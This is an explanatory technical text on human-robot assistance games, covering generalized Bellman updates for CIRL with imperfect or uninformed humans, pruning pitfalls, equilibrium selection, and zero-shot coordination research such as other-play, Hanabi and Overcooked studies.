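The same shortcut fails in the last section's equation for $V$. There, the robot's response to bread depends on its belief after seeing bread, and that belief depends on which other goals the rule assigns to bread, so the rows of the table affect one another. A conditional plan fixes the reply to bread in advance, whatever goal led the human to prepare it. The solver still has to find good replies, which it does by comparing plans.

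The kitchen with two recipes shows how little work is left. Suppose two steps remain, nothing is ready yet, and the robot's plan is to prepare meat now and then give the replies below. Ignoring the discount, the cook's Q-values are:

| Cook's action now | Robot's reply | Q if she wants a sandwich | Q if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
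| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |

Four actions and two recipes make 16 decision rules, but we only need the largest number in each column. Both maxima are 1, so no plan can beat this one. With these replies, a cook who wants a sandwich can get the bread and lose nothing, instead of signaling by doing nothing as in the last section's solution.

The modified Bellman update puts the maximum straight into the α-vector:

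$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma\,\max_{a^H} Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma).$$

Theorem 1 of the paper states that value iteration with this update finds the optimal policy in any CIRL game. This holds because the human knows $\theta$, so the solver can get her Q-values from the α-vectors, and taking the maximum discards only actions she would never choose.

### The general form

Nothing in this calculation forces the human to take the best action. The solver has all her Q-values, so it can feed them into any rule $\pi_H$ that turns Q-values into choice probabilities:

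$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{a^H}\pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s,\theta,\cdot,\sigma)\big)\,Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma).$$

This is the generalized Bellman update. The Boltzmann rule is one choice of $\pi_H$. In an additional experiment, Malik and colleagues used an ε-greedy human, who picks an action at random a fixed fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action.

The whole algorithm goes like this:

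1. At the last step, list the trivial plans.
2. Move back one step. Form every plan that combines a robot action with one of the later plans as the reply to each human action.
3. For each plan, state and goal, compute the human's Q-values from the α-vectors of the replies.
4. Convert the Q-values into choice probabilities with $\pi_H$, and use them to compute the new plan's α-vector.
5. Prune the list by removing plans that are never better than the others. Repeat from item 2 until the first step of the game.
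6. Choose the plan with the highest value at the robot's starting belief, and take its first action.

Theorem 2 says that the new update cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor on the order of $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$, the number of decision rules. On the two-ingredient kitchens from the last section, Malik and colleagues measured these times:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
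|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 s | 0.071 s |
| 3 | 394.546 s | 0.111 s |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.158 s |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.219 s |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.307 s |

Each player has three actions in these kitchens, so the theorem's factor is 9 with two recipes and 27 with three. The measured speedups are much larger, at about 63 and 3,550. One plausible reason is that the theorem covers only a single step, while surplus plans slow down pruning and can multiply again at the next step.

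Extra recipes now add little computation because they only lengthen the α-vectors, but extra ingredients still add a lot. If $N$ plans survive from the later step, the solver must form $|A^R| \cdot N^{|A^H|}$ new ones. With two ingredients and no pruning, the count goes from 3 to 81 to about 1.6 million. With three ingredients, it goes from 4 to 1,024 to about 4.4 trillion. Malik and colleagues still solved a kitchen with three ingredients in five seconds, but a solver that has to prune this heavily must not discard plans it needs for an optimal solution.

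For larger games they adapted two approximate algorithms. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) keeps plans only for a sample of beliefs. Given an hour on kitchens with five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the adapted version reached the maximum of 0.9025. The adapted version reached it again with six and seven ingredients. POMCP builds a search tree from random simulations. The adapted version keeps a running estimate of the human's Q-values for each goal at every node and uses these estimates to pick the human's simulated actions. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it averaged 0.631 against 0.429 for standard POMCP, though both figures varied a lot between runs. One of the games they solved had about $10^{10}$ states. Even so, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider planning over beliefs too slow for a robot that has to work out its strategy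 while running.

### Mistakes are allowed, ignorance isn't

The generalized update drops the first of the four assumptions in "optimal joint policy", that the human makes no mistakes, but keeps the second, that she knows the robot's strategy. This second assumption enters through the last argument of $Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma)$, because $\sigma$ is the robot's actual plan. If a programmer changes the robot's reply to tomatoes, the modelled human changes how often she prepares tomatoes before she has seen the new reply.

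The human responds to whichever plan the solver is evaluating, so she and the robot automatically agree on a convention. The common prior also matters less than before. The human in Fisac and colleagues' model has to know the robot's belief, but a conditional plan already specifies the robot's reply to each of her actions, so a human who knows the plan doesn't need to know the belief behind it. She would need the prior only to work out the plan herself.

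Malik and colleagues describe their condition on $\pi_H$ as broad, and it does allow for many ways of making decisions, including those of careful people, careless people and people with odd habits. But it assumes that every one of these people knows the robot's strategy. Even in the paper's small pilot study, the experimenters told participants which of the two robots expected to be taught.

### Two ways to model a user who does not know the plan

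The simpler way is to give the human a fixed policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s;\theta)$, which depends on the state of the world and on her goal but not on the robot's plan. The joint probability of her action and the next state is then

$$P(s',a^H \mid s,\theta,a^R) = T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s;\theta).$$

These numbers don't depend on what the robot intends to do later, so the robot faces an ordinary POMDP with only $|A^R|$ actions, which standard software can solve. The fixed policy is usually that of a literal human who makes mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compute this human's Q-values as if she worked alone, then apply the Boltzmann rule. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, model literal humans the same way.

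A fixed policy suits someone who doesn't think about the robot at all. It is a poor description of someone who thinks about it and gets it wrong. For her, the solver can compute Q-values from the plan she expects, $\hat\sigma = (\hat a^R, \hat v)$, and let the robot follow its real plan $\sigma$:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s;\theta) + \gamma\sum_{a^H}\pi_H\big(a^H \mid Q_H(s,\theta,\cdot,\hat\sigma)\big)\,Q_H(s,\theta,a^H,\sigma).$$

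The only change from the generalized update is the hat on the first $\sigma$. The human acts on the replies she expects from the robot, but the value of her action depends on the robot's actual replies. None of the papers discussed here contains this equation for whole conditional plans, but two of them use the same idea on a smaller scale. The pedagogic human in Milli and Dragan tries to teach a literal robot, and their pedagogic robot (a pragmatic robot, in the terms used here) interprets her on that basis, since its designer knows that she has a different robot in mind.

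Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do this too, and their block-building example can be worked by hand. The human places a block and the robot places the last one. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each wrong block subtracts 1. She expects a literal robot that makes some mistakes (with a β of 1). Suppose the robot's prior for her shape is 0.3. After she places a block at the side, it would think the other shape slightly more likely and would add the second side block she wants only 46 percent of the time. Her Q-value for the side is therefore 2 × 0.46 = 0.92, and her Q-value for the top is −0.24. For someone who wanted the other shape, the top would be worth 1.76 and the side 1.08. The two kinds of user therefore prefer different first blocks, even though a side block is correct for either shape.

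The real robot exploits this difference. If it assumes that she makes no mistakes, it treats a side block as proof of her shape and completes the shape correctly from any prior. She is wrong about the robot throughout, but this does her no harm, because the action that works best with the literal robot is also right for the real one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this holds in games where every goal has its own action and taking that action carries no penalty. It may not hold in other games.

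The equation with $\hat\sigma$ doesn't specify what the human concludes when the robot does something that $\hat\sigma$ rules out. A cook who expects the robot to fetch bread and sees it fetch meat will revise her expectations somehow, and the designer has to supply a model of how. The equation also doesn't cover some other kinds of ignorance. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models a human who knows only some rows of the payoff table, so she doesn't know what some of the actions are worth.

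### One step with paperclips and staples

We can easily calculate the difference between a careless user and an uninformed one in the paperclip and staple game. Let $\theta = 0.49$ and $\beta = 0.5$, and suppose the robot makes more of whatever the human made.

A human who knows the plan has Q-values of 46.92 for two staples, 51 for one of each and 45.08 for two paperclips. The Boltzmann rule gives these options relative weights of $e^{-2.04}$, 1 and $e^{-2.96}$, so she makes two staples with probability 0.11, one of each with probability 0.85 and two paperclips with probability 0.04. The expected total is 50.3.

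A human who counts only her own output has Q-values of 1.02, 1 and 0.98. She chooses each option with probability close to one third, and the expected total is 47.7.

The table adds a user who expects the reversed code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples". It also adds a second goal, $\theta = 0.1$, where the human strongly prefers staples. All the totals are calculated from the payoffs in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and the robot is the same throughout.

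| Her Q-values count | θ = 0.49, no mistakes | θ = 0.49, β = 0.5 | θ = 0.1, no mistakes | θ = 0.1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's actual replies | 51.0 | 50.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Only her own output | 46.9 | 47.7 | 82.8 | 57.1 |
| The replies of the reversed code | 51.0 | 50.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

At $\theta = 0.49$, the user who counts only her own output earns more with mistakes than without them, because she sometimes mistakenly picks the option that an informed user would choose. At $\theta = 0.1$, her ignorance causes no loss, and the whole loss of 25.7 comes from mistakes. The user with the reversed code does fine at 0.49, where both codes assign the same reply to "one of each". At 0.1 she confidently asks for the wrong product, and being more careful would not help her.

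Fisac and colleagues recognise that a real human cannot see the robot's belief. They assume she can "compute it or infer it from the robot's behavior", and they treat her errors as noise in her choices. The table suggests that treating errors as noise works only when they are small. At $\theta = 0.49$ an informed human prefers one of each, while a human who counts only her own output prefers two staples. Lowering $\beta$ makes the informed human less consistent, but she still prefers one of each for every $\beta$ above zero.

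Using the same $\beta$ for different models of the human can also be misleading. The informed human's Q-values can differ by up to 92 points, while those of the human who counts only her own output never differ by more than 2, so $\beta = 0.5$ makes the informed human careful and the other nearly random. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the nearly random human would earn about 52.6, hardly more than the 51.5 the team gets when the robot can't see her work. A literal human who makes no mistakes earns 69.0. A designer who estimates $\beta$ from experienced users and uses it to model newcomers could greatly underestimate how much the newcomers' actions reveal.

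In this game the error would not yet change the robot's action, because after two staples from the nearly random user the mean of $\theta$ is about 0.42, still below the 4/9 at which the robot stops making staples. If $\beta$ fell below about 0.34, a robot built for her should ignore what she made and always produce the mixed batch.

### When a better reply lowers the total

Theorem 1 covers a human who makes no mistakes. Its proof relies on a maximum over her actions, which the general form of the Bellman update does not have. A short calculation, not in Malik and colleagues' paper, shows that this difference matters for a Boltzmann-rational human.

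Let $Q_a$ be her Q-value for action $a$, $\pi_a$ the probability that she takes it, and $V = \sum_a \pi_a Q_a$ the value she can expect. If the robot's reply to $a$ improves slightly, $V$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial Q_a} = \pi_a\big(1 + \beta(Q_a - V)\big).$$

This is negative whenever $Q_a$ is more than $1/\beta$ below $V$. With $\beta = 0.5$ and two actions worth 10 and 0, the expected value is 9.93. If the robot learns to recover from the bad action, raising that action's value to 2, the expected value falls to 9.86. The expected value keeps falling until the bad action is worth about 7.4, and returns to 9.93 only when the bad action is worth nearly as much as the good one.

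The rescue makes the mistake less harmful, so she makes it more often. This can only happen if she knows about the rescue. If her policy is fixed, or her Q-values come from a plan she wrongly expects, she makes the mistake at rate $\pi_a$ regardless of the rescue, and a better reply never lowers the expected reward.

Boltzmann averaging causes a related problem in reinforcement learning. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that it is not a non-expansion, so a small error in the Q-values can become a larger error in their average. With Q-values of 10 and 2 and $\beta = 0.5$, raising the first and lowering the second by the same small amount moves the average by about 1.1 times that amount. According to *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018), Littman found a counterexample in 1996 showing that a Bellman update built on this average is not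 a contraction, so repeating it is not guaranteed to bring two estimates closer together.

This casts some doubt on the error bound that Malik and colleagues prove for their version of PBVI. Their proof requires each update to be a contraction, which they show by holding fixed the α-vectors that determine the human's choices. But when an approximate solver gets those vectors slightly wrong, a Boltzmann-rational human's choice probabilities also change. The bound may still hold for such a human, but the proof does not seem to establish that.

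Pruning has a more definite problem. In an ordinary POMDP, a solver can safely discard a plan if another is better in every state, because swapping in the better plan as a reply can only raise the total. With a Boltzmann-rational human, the same swap can lower the total, so the solver may discard a plan it should have kept.

In a small counterexample, the human takes a good or a bad action, and the robot then either helps or stands idle. After the good action, helping gives a total of 10 and idling gives 9. After the bad action, helping gives 2 and idling gives 0. Helping is better in both states, so the solver prunes idling. The only plan left is to help in either case, which is worth 9.86 at $\beta = 0.5$. Helping only after the good action is worth 9.93, but the solver can no longer build that plan.

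With pruning, the algorithm does not always return the optimal plan for a Boltzmann-rational human. The loss is bounded, at least if the solver discards a plan only when a single other plan is at least as good in every state. A Boltzmann-rational human's expected value is at most $\ln|A^H|/\beta$ below her best Q-value, and each of her decisions can add at most that much to the loss. Pruning remains safe for a human who makes no mistakes, an ε-greedy human and any human with a fixed policy, because in those models improving one reply never makes a serious mistake more likely.

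It isn't obvious that a designer should want the missing 0.07. The better plan gains it by leaving a mistake unrepaired, even though repairing it would be better once it has happened. Fisac and colleagues' robot would repair the mistake, because it chooses the best action for its current belief at every step. A robot that replans after each move would do the same. Leaving the mistake alone is better only if the robot is committed to doing so and the user knows this beforehand. With a user who doesn't know the plan, the robot just loses two points every time she makes a mistake.

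## Choosing between several joint policies that all work

The generalized update assumes that the human's and robot's conventions never conflict. In practice, the robot follows one plan, and the user may be following a different one that would have worked just as well if the robot had followed it too.

### Buttons and objects

In a simple example from Fisac and colleagues, a human can press a blue or a red button, and the robot can pick up a blue or a red object. Pairing each button with the object of the same color seems natural, but pairing it with the other object works equally well. If she thinks the robot reads the blue button as a request for the red object, she should press blue when she wants red, and if she does, the robot should respond to blue by picking up the red object. She always gets the object she wants if she and the robot use the same pairing, and never does if they use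 different ones.

A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if each is a best response to the other. When a game has several equilibria, the players have to settle on one, a problem game theorists call equilibrium selection. In many games the players also prefer different equilibria, but in an assistance game the human and the robot share the reward, so they only have to pick the same one.

With $n$ buttons and $n$ objects, there are $n!$ perfect codes, one for each way of pairing them up. If the human and the robot each pick a code at random, the robot's code links the button she presses to the object she wants with probability $1/n$. With five buttons, there are 120 perfect codes, and she gets the right object 20 percent of the time, the same as if the robot ignored the buttons and picked up an object at random.

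### The reversed code for paperclips and staples

In the reversed code for the paperclip and staple game, the human makes two paperclips when she wants staples. The robot replies with 90 staples, and the total reward is $2\theta + 90(1-\theta) = 90 - 88\theta$. One of each still leads to 51, so she should switch to it where $90 - 88\theta = 51$, at $\theta = 39/88 \approx 0.443$. By symmetry, she should switch again at $49/88 \approx 0.557$. After two paperclips, the robot's mean for $\theta$ is about 0.22, so 90 staples is its best reply. Neither side can gain by changing alone, which makes the reversed code an equilibrium. Its expected total is

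$$2\int_0^{39/88}(90-88\theta)\,d\theta + 51\cdot\tfrac{10}{88} \approx 68.28,$$

against 69.27 for the natural code. The difference of 0.99 arises because the two items the human makes herself are usually the kind she doesn't want.

Now suppose the human uses the natural code and the robot uses the reversed one. When she makes two staples, it makes 90 paperclips, for a total of $2(1-\theta) + 90\theta = 2 + 88\theta$. The average is

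$$2\int_0^{41/92}(2+88\theta)\,d\theta + 51\cdot\tfrac{10}{92} \approx 24.80.$$

The table gives the other combinations. All of these averages are calculated from the payoffs in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Human | Robot uses natural code | Robot uses reversed code | Robot always makes 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses natural code | 69.27 | 24.80 | 51.49 |
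| Uses reversed code | 23.87 | 68.28 | 50.51 |
| Maximizes her own output | 69.00 | 24.00 | 51.50 |

A mismatch lowers the score by about 45 points, while choosing the worse code lowers it by only one. If the human and the robot each picked one of the two codes by coin toss, they would average 46.6, less than if the robot ignored the human completely. Unlike in the button example, mismatched codes are worse on average than no communication, because the robot gives up a safe option when it acts on the human's signal.

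A designer who doesn't know which code users follow can work out how much confidence the robot needs. Suppose a share $p$ of users follows the natural code and the rest follow the reversed one. A robot that reads them all by the natural code beats the mixed batch if

$$69.27p + 23.87(1-p) > 51.49p + 50.51(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.60. Below about 0.40 the robot should use the reversed code, and in between it should make 50 of each whatever she does.

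In practice the natural code is much safer than this suggests, because it also works for literal users, who have no code in mind. That seems a good reason to choose conventions that a user would follow by accident. The buttons lack this advantage, because pressing one does nothing for the user unless the robot responds.

### Equal optima and inferior equilibria

All $n!$ button codes earn the same reward, so two engineers who solve that game separately can each find an optimal joint policy and still build incompatible robots. In the paperclip game, they would both find the natural code because it earns more than any other, and a planner that compares total rewards will never return the reversed code.

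A learning algorithm might settle on an equilibrium that is not the best one. The human's three actions can be matched one-to-one with the robot's three replies in six ways. All six are equilibria, worth between 68.28 and 69.27 by the same arithmetic, so alternating best responses can stop at any of them. In self-play, a common way to train agents, one algorithm controls both players and improves them by having them play together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that self-play can also end in an inefficient equilibrium, and that a large literature tries to push it toward better ones.

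Better optimization solves that problem, but not the one in the buttons example. It may not even help a user much. If she expects the natural code, a robot that has learned the reversed one will serve her very badly, even though it scored only 1.4 percent below the best possible in training.

### Focal points

People are often good at this kind of problem. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend you got separated from in New York City. Nothing in the payoffs favors one meeting place, but some places, called focal points, stand out, and each friend can expect the other to think of them. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to take focal points into account, but leave open how to do so.

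In the button example, the robot's designer can pick the code that matches colors. A planner cannot find this code by itself because the reward doesn't depend on the colors, so the designer has to supply it and be right about what stands out to users.

Different reasoners can find different things obvious. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, using agents built on large language models. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob by turning a light bulb on or off, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove a wall so that he sees the animal himself, which reduces the reward by 5. She can also end the game for a reward of 1. If Bob guesses the animal, the reward is 10 for a right answer and -10 for a wrong one. If he declines to guess, it is 0.5.

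Alice and Bob earn 10 if they share a code for the light and lose 10 if they don't. Removing the wall earns a certain 5, so when Bob acts on the light, signaling is better only if Alice is more than 75 percent sure that he shares her code. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but chose "on" for cat because an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.

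The experimenters also told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a stable sense of what is natural could have used this to earn the full 10. Instead, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75 percent of cases to about 5 percent. In the rest, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. More capable models were not reliably better. Some small models removed the wall almost every time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

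To fix this, Hayler and colleagues give all the agents the same written principles for coordinating. With these in the prompt, mixed pairs consistently took the safe 5. This works among agents whose developers agree on the text, but a user hasn't read it.

Another approach is to train agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects in a scene, so that they rely less on habits formed with their training partners. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* that this improves coordination with unfamiliar partners. The method should help agents coordinate with people to the extent that people notice the same objects.

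### Trying again until it works

Players who meet repeatedly don't have to coordinate on their first try. Craig Boutilier proposed a method in 1999, which Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) summarize in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Whenever a situation has several optimal actions, the players choose among them at random until they happen to coordinate. With two buttons, two players who pick codes at random match half the time, so on average they fail once before their first match, and they can keep the code after that.

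The randomness matters because if both sides always switched codes after a failure, they would fail again and could go on failing forever.

Boutilier's method is for games in which both players see everything relevant, but in an assistance game the robot doesn't know $\theta$. When it hands over the blue object, it can't tell whether that was the right one unless the user shows it, for example by giving the object back. The user also has to tolerate the failures, which is reasonable if the robot fetches objects but less so if it cuts things up. The method can't be used in the paperclip game, because the robot acts only once.

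### Other-play

Hu and colleagues wanted agents that can coordinate with a stranger without practicing together first, which researchers call zero-shot coordination. In their main example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine better levers and earns 1 in training. But a separately trained agent will probably have picked another of the nine, so two such agents average about 0.11 together. The lever that pays 0.9 is a better choice, because it is the only one that both players can single out without having met.

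Other-play turns this idea into a training objective. The designer lists the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabeling its states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged. In the lever game, these are the ways of shuffling the nine equal levers. The algorithm then looks for the pair of policies that does best when a random relabeling $\phi$ is applied to one of them:

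$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big].$$

A policy of pulling one particular lever among the nine now fails eight times out of nine, while the policy of pulling the 0.9 lever is unaffected.

Hu and colleagues tried this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they exchange hints about color or rank so that they can play the cards in the right order. Swapping the colors leaves the rules unchanged, so during training each agent saw the colors in a different random order. The baseline was SAD, then a leading self-play method. Some versions also had to predict whether a card was playable, which gave them a reason to use what hints literally convey. The experimenters trained 12 models with each method, then measured cross-play by pairing models from separate training runs:

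| Training method | With its own training partner | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column are nearly identical, so testing each model only with its training partner would not have revealed the problem. One SAD agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", but the agent it was paired with took the hint to mean "play your second card".

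They then asked 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with the best other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Nobody told them anything about either agent. The players averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, with two ties. The study was small, but the comparison was fair because the experimenters had chosen a self-play agent that did well in cross-play, averaging 20.99. So a high cross-play score does not guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

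In the paperclip game, other-play selects the natural code because it earns more than the other code, and both are unchanged by the game's symmetry, which swaps paperclips with staples and $\theta$ with $1-\theta$. If the human's own two items were worth nothing, her three actions would be interchangeable labels. No code would work after a random relabeling, so the robot would always make the mixed batch. Her items are worth at most 2 points out of 92, but they give her actions a meaning that both sides can work out.

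Treating labels as meaningless can discard useful information. Swapping the buttons doesn't change the reward, so other-play would ignore their colors, even though most people would use color as a clue.

Treutlein and colleagues also found that several policies can maximize the other-play objective and not work together. Hu and colleagues had assumed there was only one when they argued that other-play is the best algorithm for two designers to agree on if they share no labels. Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers, twice, and happen to choose the same one the first time. They can now both repeat their choice or both switch. Either rule works under any relabeling, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they choose different levers and fail.

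Treutlein and colleagues repair the algorithm by adding a rule for breaking such ties, and they prove that the result is optimal for the problem as they formalize it. But the rule is itself an arbitrary convention that the designers have to agree on in advance, which is what the work was trying to avoid. Treutlein and colleagues therefore conclude that their formal problem was the wrong one.

In an assistance game, the bigger difficulty is that other-play relies on the partner reasoning the same way. If the user picks one of the levers with a reward of 1 while the robot picks the 0.9 lever, the robot gets no reward.

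### Overcooked

The best-known evidence that self-play fails with people comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate the soup and deliver it for a reward of 20. The agent knows the goal is onion soup, so there is no $\theta$ to learn, and the game tests only how well the two cooks work together.

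The experiment used five kitchen layouts and compared three main types of agent. The first trained by self-play, the second trained in a small population of similar agents, and the third trained with a simple model of a human fitted to recordings of people playing together.

In simulation, each agent played with a second human model fitted to separate recordings. The self-play and population-trained agents had done very well with agents trained the same way, but with the simulated human they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. The agent trained with a human model did much better.

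The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with a single type of agent. The agent trained with a human model earned more than the other two in three layouts and about matched the better of them in the other two. Across all layouts, its advantage over both self-play (p = .01) and the population (p < .01) was statistically significant.

That result depends somewhat on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games, including some where people seemed to be testing the agent's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06). A designer might want to keep them, since real users also test a new robot's limits.

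The failures often looked like clashing conventions. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually expected everyone to move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another layout, the agents used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. People learned to work around some of these habits during a game. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is why the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation, where the human model couldn't adapt.

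Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation but thought it unlikely. A self-play agent sees only the situations that it and its copy produce. When a person does something else, the agent may play badly because the situation is new, even if no convention is involved. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *OvercookedV2* by also training agents on situations that might arise with unfamiliar partners. They concluded that most of the failures in Overcooked happen because agents see too few situations in training, and that the game is therefore unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Their new version of the game includes tasks in which the partners have to work out a protocol while they play.

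The 2019 study still shows that self-play agents made poor partners for people, but Gessler and colleagues' result changes the likely remedy. If the main problem is unfamiliar situations, broader training can fix it without anyone agreeing on a convention. However, broader training would not teach a robot an arbitrary convention, such as which button means blue.

### Training with varied partners

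The most popular remedy is to train the robot with many different partners. In the standard version, fictitious co-play, the designer trains several agents by self-play and saves copies of each from early, middle and late in training. The robot then learns to do well with all of these copies. Because it can't know which partner it will get, it has an incentive to watch its partner and adjust.

Training an agent with a varied population of partners helps only if the agent has time to observe a new partner before it must coordinate. Treutlein and colleagues point out that in the lever game, the best response to a population of self-play agents is to pick at random among the nine better levers, which succeeds one time in nine. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi and got poor cross-play results, which in hindsight didn't surprise them because the approach also fails in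 the lever game.

The training partners also have to cover the conventions people use. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi on partners with deliberately different conventions and tested it with 25 people. These users followed several conventions in the ring-shaped kitchen, so a robot built for only one would have misread some users. CoMeDi was the only agent with which users scored higher on average than with an expert human partner.

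Partners who differ in their habits may still all want the same thing. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup. A human who dislikes onions uses only tomatoes. An agent trained by fictitious co-play added onions anyway, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. This is a serious gap in an assistance game, where the robot is supposed to learn the user's preference.

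*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that infers which strategy its partner is using. In the study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than two leading alternatives, one of which was the best response to a population of partners.

Other researchers vary the setting as well as the partner. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, argue that training with diverse partners is often not enough to prepare an agent for new ones. They block some states of the game to create virtual variants, which expose the agent to a wider range of imperfect partners, and they report good results with people.

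In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues vary both the partners and the environments. They train partners by self-play across many automatically generated kitchens, then train the final agent with those partners in equally varied kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

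One of their tests is close to a lever game. Two agents on a grid earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play across many grids could handle new goal locations with a familiar partner, but with a new partner they earned only about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' agent. So varied environments did not stop self-play agents from forming private conventions. The grid is a better test of this than the original kitchens because it separates the effect of a new partner from that of an unfamiliar location.

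Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with their agent and five others, in two layouts. Their agent scored highest, although it had never trained on either layout and four of the others had. Participants also rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating. Its training partners included some that preferred to go clockwise around the ring and some that preferred counterclockwise, so it had trained with both habits that caused collisions in 2019.

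Training with more diverse partners doesn't always produce better results. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, CoMeDi's training partners varied more in behavior than theirs did, but CoMeDi did worse with people. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that extra diversity is harmful. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent picks up a partner's general skill level more than the partner's specific intentions.

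In the button problem, the robot has to infer the user's specific intention, and watching her press buttons is not enough. Suppose the robot thinks the two codes are equally likely and that the user is equally likely to want either object. If she presses blue, she may want the blue object and be using the natural code, or want the red one and be using the reversed code. The two explanations are equally likely, and they stay that way even if she presses blue another hundred times. The robot needs evidence about her goal that doesn't depend on the code, such as how she reacts to the object it brings or what she picks up when she works alone.

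## Calculating the loss when the user does not know the robot's strategy

A designer often can't find out in advance how a particular user will act, but can calculate the loss from a wrong guess. The simplest calculation has two kinds of user, literal and pedagogic, and two kinds of robot, one built for each. That makes four pairs, and in two of them the robot is built for the other kind of user.

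### Building the table

Milli and Dragan define the four strategies one after another:

1. The literal human, $H_0$, ignores the robot's learning.
2. The literal robot, $R_0$, is the best response to $H_0$.
3. The pedagogic human, $H_1$, adapts her behavior to $R_0$.
4. The pragmatic robot, $R_1$, is the best response to $H_1$.

In the optimal joint policy, by contrast, the pedagogic human responds to the robot she actually has.

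Each pair has a payoff $U(H,R)$, the reward it can expect on average. If the human acts once and the robot then replies once, this is

$$U(H,R) = \sum_\theta P_0(\theta)\sum_{a^H} H(a^H \mid \theta)\; r\big(a^H, R(a^H);\theta\big),$$

where $r$ is the shared reward and $R(a^H)$ is the robot's reply. For longer games, it is usually easier to simulate each pair many times and take the average.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It knows the pavement is always fine, and it watches the human take one walk. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both kinds of human stay on the pavement.

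Suppose the robot starts at even odds. If it sees the human on the grass, it knows that grass is allowed. If it sees her on the pavement, a literal robot computes

$$P(\text{allowed} \mid \text{pavement}) = \frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot 1} = \tfrac13.$$

A pragmatic robot puts the probability at 0, because a pedagogic human would have used the grass if she could.

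Milli and Dragan's example has no payoffs, so this calculation uses invented ones. After watching the human, the robot makes its own trip. Crossing the grass earns 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and a detour along the pavement earns 0. The human's walk also earns 0.

If the robot assigns probability $p$ to grass being allowed, its expected reward from crossing is $3p-(1-p) = 4p-1$, so it should cross whenever $p$ is above 1/4. The literal robot's probability of 1/3 is above this threshold, so it crosses whichever route the human took. The pragmatic robot crosses only if it saw her on the grass.

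| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

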